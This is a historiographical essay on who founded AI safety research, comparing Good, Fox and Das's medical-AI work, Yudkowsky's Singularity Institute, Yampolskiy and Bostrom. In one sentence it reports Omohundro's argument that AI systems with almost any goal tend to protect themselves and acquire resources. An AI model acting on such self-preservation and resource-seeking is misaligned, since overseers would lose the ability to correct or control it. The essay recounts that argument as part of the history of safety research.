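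There is better evidence that Good influenced the conference. Michie gave the participants Good's paper on the first "ultraintelligent machine", and the two had been close friends since they worked together as wartime codebreakers. In 1970 Good had also called for an association to consider the consequences of such machines. Michie began discussing a conference with the Rockefeller Foundation in August of that year, though there is no evidence that Good's appeal was the reason.

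### *Safe and Sound*

The Singularity Institute opened in the same month that MIT Press and AAAI Press published *Safe and Sound: Artificial Intelligence in Hazardous Applications*, by John Fox and Subrata Das. *Timeline of AI safety* records the institute but not the book.

Fox had trained in experimental psychology and led a medical AI group at a British cancer charity. *Safe and Sound* describes PROforma, a language for specifying medical decisions and treatment plans in formal logic. Because doctors would use the programs on real patients, Fox and Das wanted design tools that could give some guarantee of quality. They also discussed how to manage hazards from autonomous software. Fox (2001) announced *Safe and Sound* to other AI researchers in *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*, saying that the book treated safety as a critical research issue for the whole field.

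The book followed a decade of work on the same problem. In a 1990 editorial, Fox had called for decision programs that let people find out why an error happened and, where practical, let a skilled supervisor overrule them. He also mentioned calls to restrict unsupervised systems in safety-critical settings, citing a 1989 report from a group that Boden chaired. Fox and Das therefore have a strong claim under the rules about aim and method, and they were part of a British discussion that is mostly missing from the histories above.

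At least one prominent safety researcher knew their book, *Safe and Sound*. Muehlhauser mentioned it in his opening question when he interviewed Fox for MIRI around 2014 (*John Fox on AI safety*). He called Fox's subject "AI safety", and Fox accepted the label without comment. Ladkin, however, doubted that "AI safety" had anything to do with what system-safety specialists mean by safety.

The interview is evidence of readership but not of influence, because MIRI had formed its own views long before. If a researcher had adopted PROforma, or the approach to hazards in *Safe and Sound*, that would be better evidence that the book helped shape the present field. In the interview, Fox said that his group's clinical programs had succeeded but that its attempts to make companies manage safety actively had not gained enough "traction". He had once assumed that AI developers would accept a duty of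 care, as drug companies must, but now called that assumption naive and expected the industry to need regulation. He also saw no convincing reason to think that existing techniques could guarantee the safety of an AGI.

### Who named the field, and who founded it

The University of Louisville's *Q&A* (2024) with Yampolskiy credits him with coining "AI safety" in a 2011 publication and calls him one of the first computer scientists to research the subject formally. Lifeboat Foundation also credits him with the term and adds that he is "recognized as a founding researcher in the field". Louisville employs Yampolskiy, and Lifeboat was announcing an award it had given him, so neither had much reason to look for earlier candidates.

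Similar language was in use earlier. Fox's 1990 editorial had "Safe expert systems" in its title, and Fox (1993), in *On the soundness and safety of expert systems*, used "safety" for the same kind of AI program. The subject line of the 2001 announcement began "Safety in AI". None of these contains the exact phrase "AI safety", so the claim that Yampolskiy introduced it in print may be right. But the phrase could easily have appeared earlier online. Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed some of their ideas on the Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991, and Muehlhauser could not publish its early archive without permission from everyone involved.

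The claim that Yampolskiy was among the first to do formal research on the subject is much weaker, because Fox, Weld, Etzioni and Gordon were all doing such research in the 1990s. Yampolskiy cited Gordon's papers as research that was already under way.

Even undisputed credit for coining a field's name would not make someone its founder. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the journalist Mitchell Waldrop introduced the term "machine ethics" in a 1987 article that called for a theory and practice of it. Histories of machine ethics usually begin with people like the Andersons, who adopted the term years later and built a program.

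Yudkowsky has a better claim to be a founder, but histories often simplify it. Burden and co-authors write that he founded the Singularity Institute, while *Timeline of AI safety* lists three founders. From 2000 to 2006 the institute's official mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It was trying to build the technology as well as make it safe, so anyone who calls RLHF capabilities research because it made AI more useful should have similar doubts about the institute's early work. Yudkowsky has also said that most of his work from before 2002 is obsolete, which seems to include *Creating Friendly AI*. That document can still be the earliest work of its kind, but it is a poor guide to what the institute later believed.

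### First to say it, organize it, study it or influence others

Arguments about founders often mix up four achievements. The easiest to claim is the first statement of the problem, because one sentence is enough. Burden and co-authors quote Good's famous 1965 passage on machines that design better machines. Muehlhauser found that Good had made the same argument in 1959, when he also wrote that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". A reader of Muehlhauser's post then pointed to a hint of the argument from 1951. Closer reading may move the date back further.

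The first organization is easier to identify. Good asked for one in 1970 and Michie tried to keep a working group together, but in these histories the Singularity Institute is the first organization that was set up to deal with superintelligence and lasted.

No single research program came first, because Fox's group and the Singularity Institute studied different dangers. Fox's group started earlier and had working systems in hospitals. The institute was the first of the two to study the problem of an AI that improves itself beyond human control, although its work in those years was entirely theoretical.

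The evidence on influence favors treating the people around Bostrom and Yudkowsky as the founders. Vinge drew heavily on Good in a 1993 essay that spread the idea of an intelligence explosion. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, and Bostrom developed the argument further. Burden and co-authors say that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then helped attract researchers and money to the field. There is no comparable record of influence for the Serbelloni conference or *Safe and Sound*. Good stated the problem decades before Yudkowsky did, and Fox studied AI accidents first, but far more of today's safety researchers came to the subject through Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

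### Who gains from each date

Dating the field from 1863 or 1959 credits essayists and mathematicians, and helps answer people who dismiss the fear of AI as a recent fashion. If the field starts in the early 1990s, the credit goes to people who built software for hospitals, and regulating AI the way medicine is regulated looks like a natural next step.

Starting the history in 2000 gives credit to the Singularity Institute and the early community's funders. *Timeline of AI safety* names Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn among those funders. This starting date takes credit from almost everyone who worked on existing machines. Starting in 2011 mainly benefits Yampolskiy and his university. Starting in the mid-2010s gives more of the credit to university researchers and company laboratories, and treats the amateurs and philosophers as background.

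Krueger says the existential-risk community adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015 to include practical problems. If that is right, a history that starts with the name credits the community for widening its own scope, although people like Fox had already been working on such problems for 25 years.

None of this shows that anyone chose a date to gain credit, and Muehlhauser's case is evidence against that motive. He worked for Yudkowsky's institute, yet concluded that the ideas had not come from "a Few Great Men". When a reader asked why the list was worth compiling, the reply was that history could reduce "unwarranted hero worship".

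### One origin or several

A history has better grounds for naming several origins than one if people began working on the problem independently and later researchers used more than one of these lines of work. A long list of early names is not enough, because some of those people may have had no influence on later research.

AI safety in the broad sense passes this test. Altman's mathematics for telephone networks developed separately from the concern about superintelligence, and OpenAI's Safety Gym later drew on that mathematics while pursuing an agenda that the concern had helped inspire. Independent discovery also happened within the debate about catastrophe. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the risks of advanced AI at length in a 2004 book, and MIRI itself later judged that his analysis seemed independent of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work. Posner's book is good evidence that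 more than one person could arrive at the worry, but not that the book started a research program.

The existential-risk community has occasionally traced AI safety to more than one origin too. The Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2024* (2024) honored three people for laying the foundations of computer ethics and AI safety: Omohundro, James Moor, and Batya Friedman, who founded a method of designing technology around human values. The award is meant for people who have not had enough recognition, so it is weak evidence of who mattered most. Bostrom built on Omohundro's work, and machine ethicists used Moor's categories, but the announcement gives no example of an alignment researcher who built on Friedman's work.

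A single origin fits the narrower existential-risk community much better. Its members had been talking on mailing lists before 2000, but the Singularity Institute gave them an organization, and many later members came to the subject through Yudkowsky's writing. A history of that community can reasonably begin in July 2000 and leave out Fox and Das, as long as it isn't presented as a history of all AI safety research.
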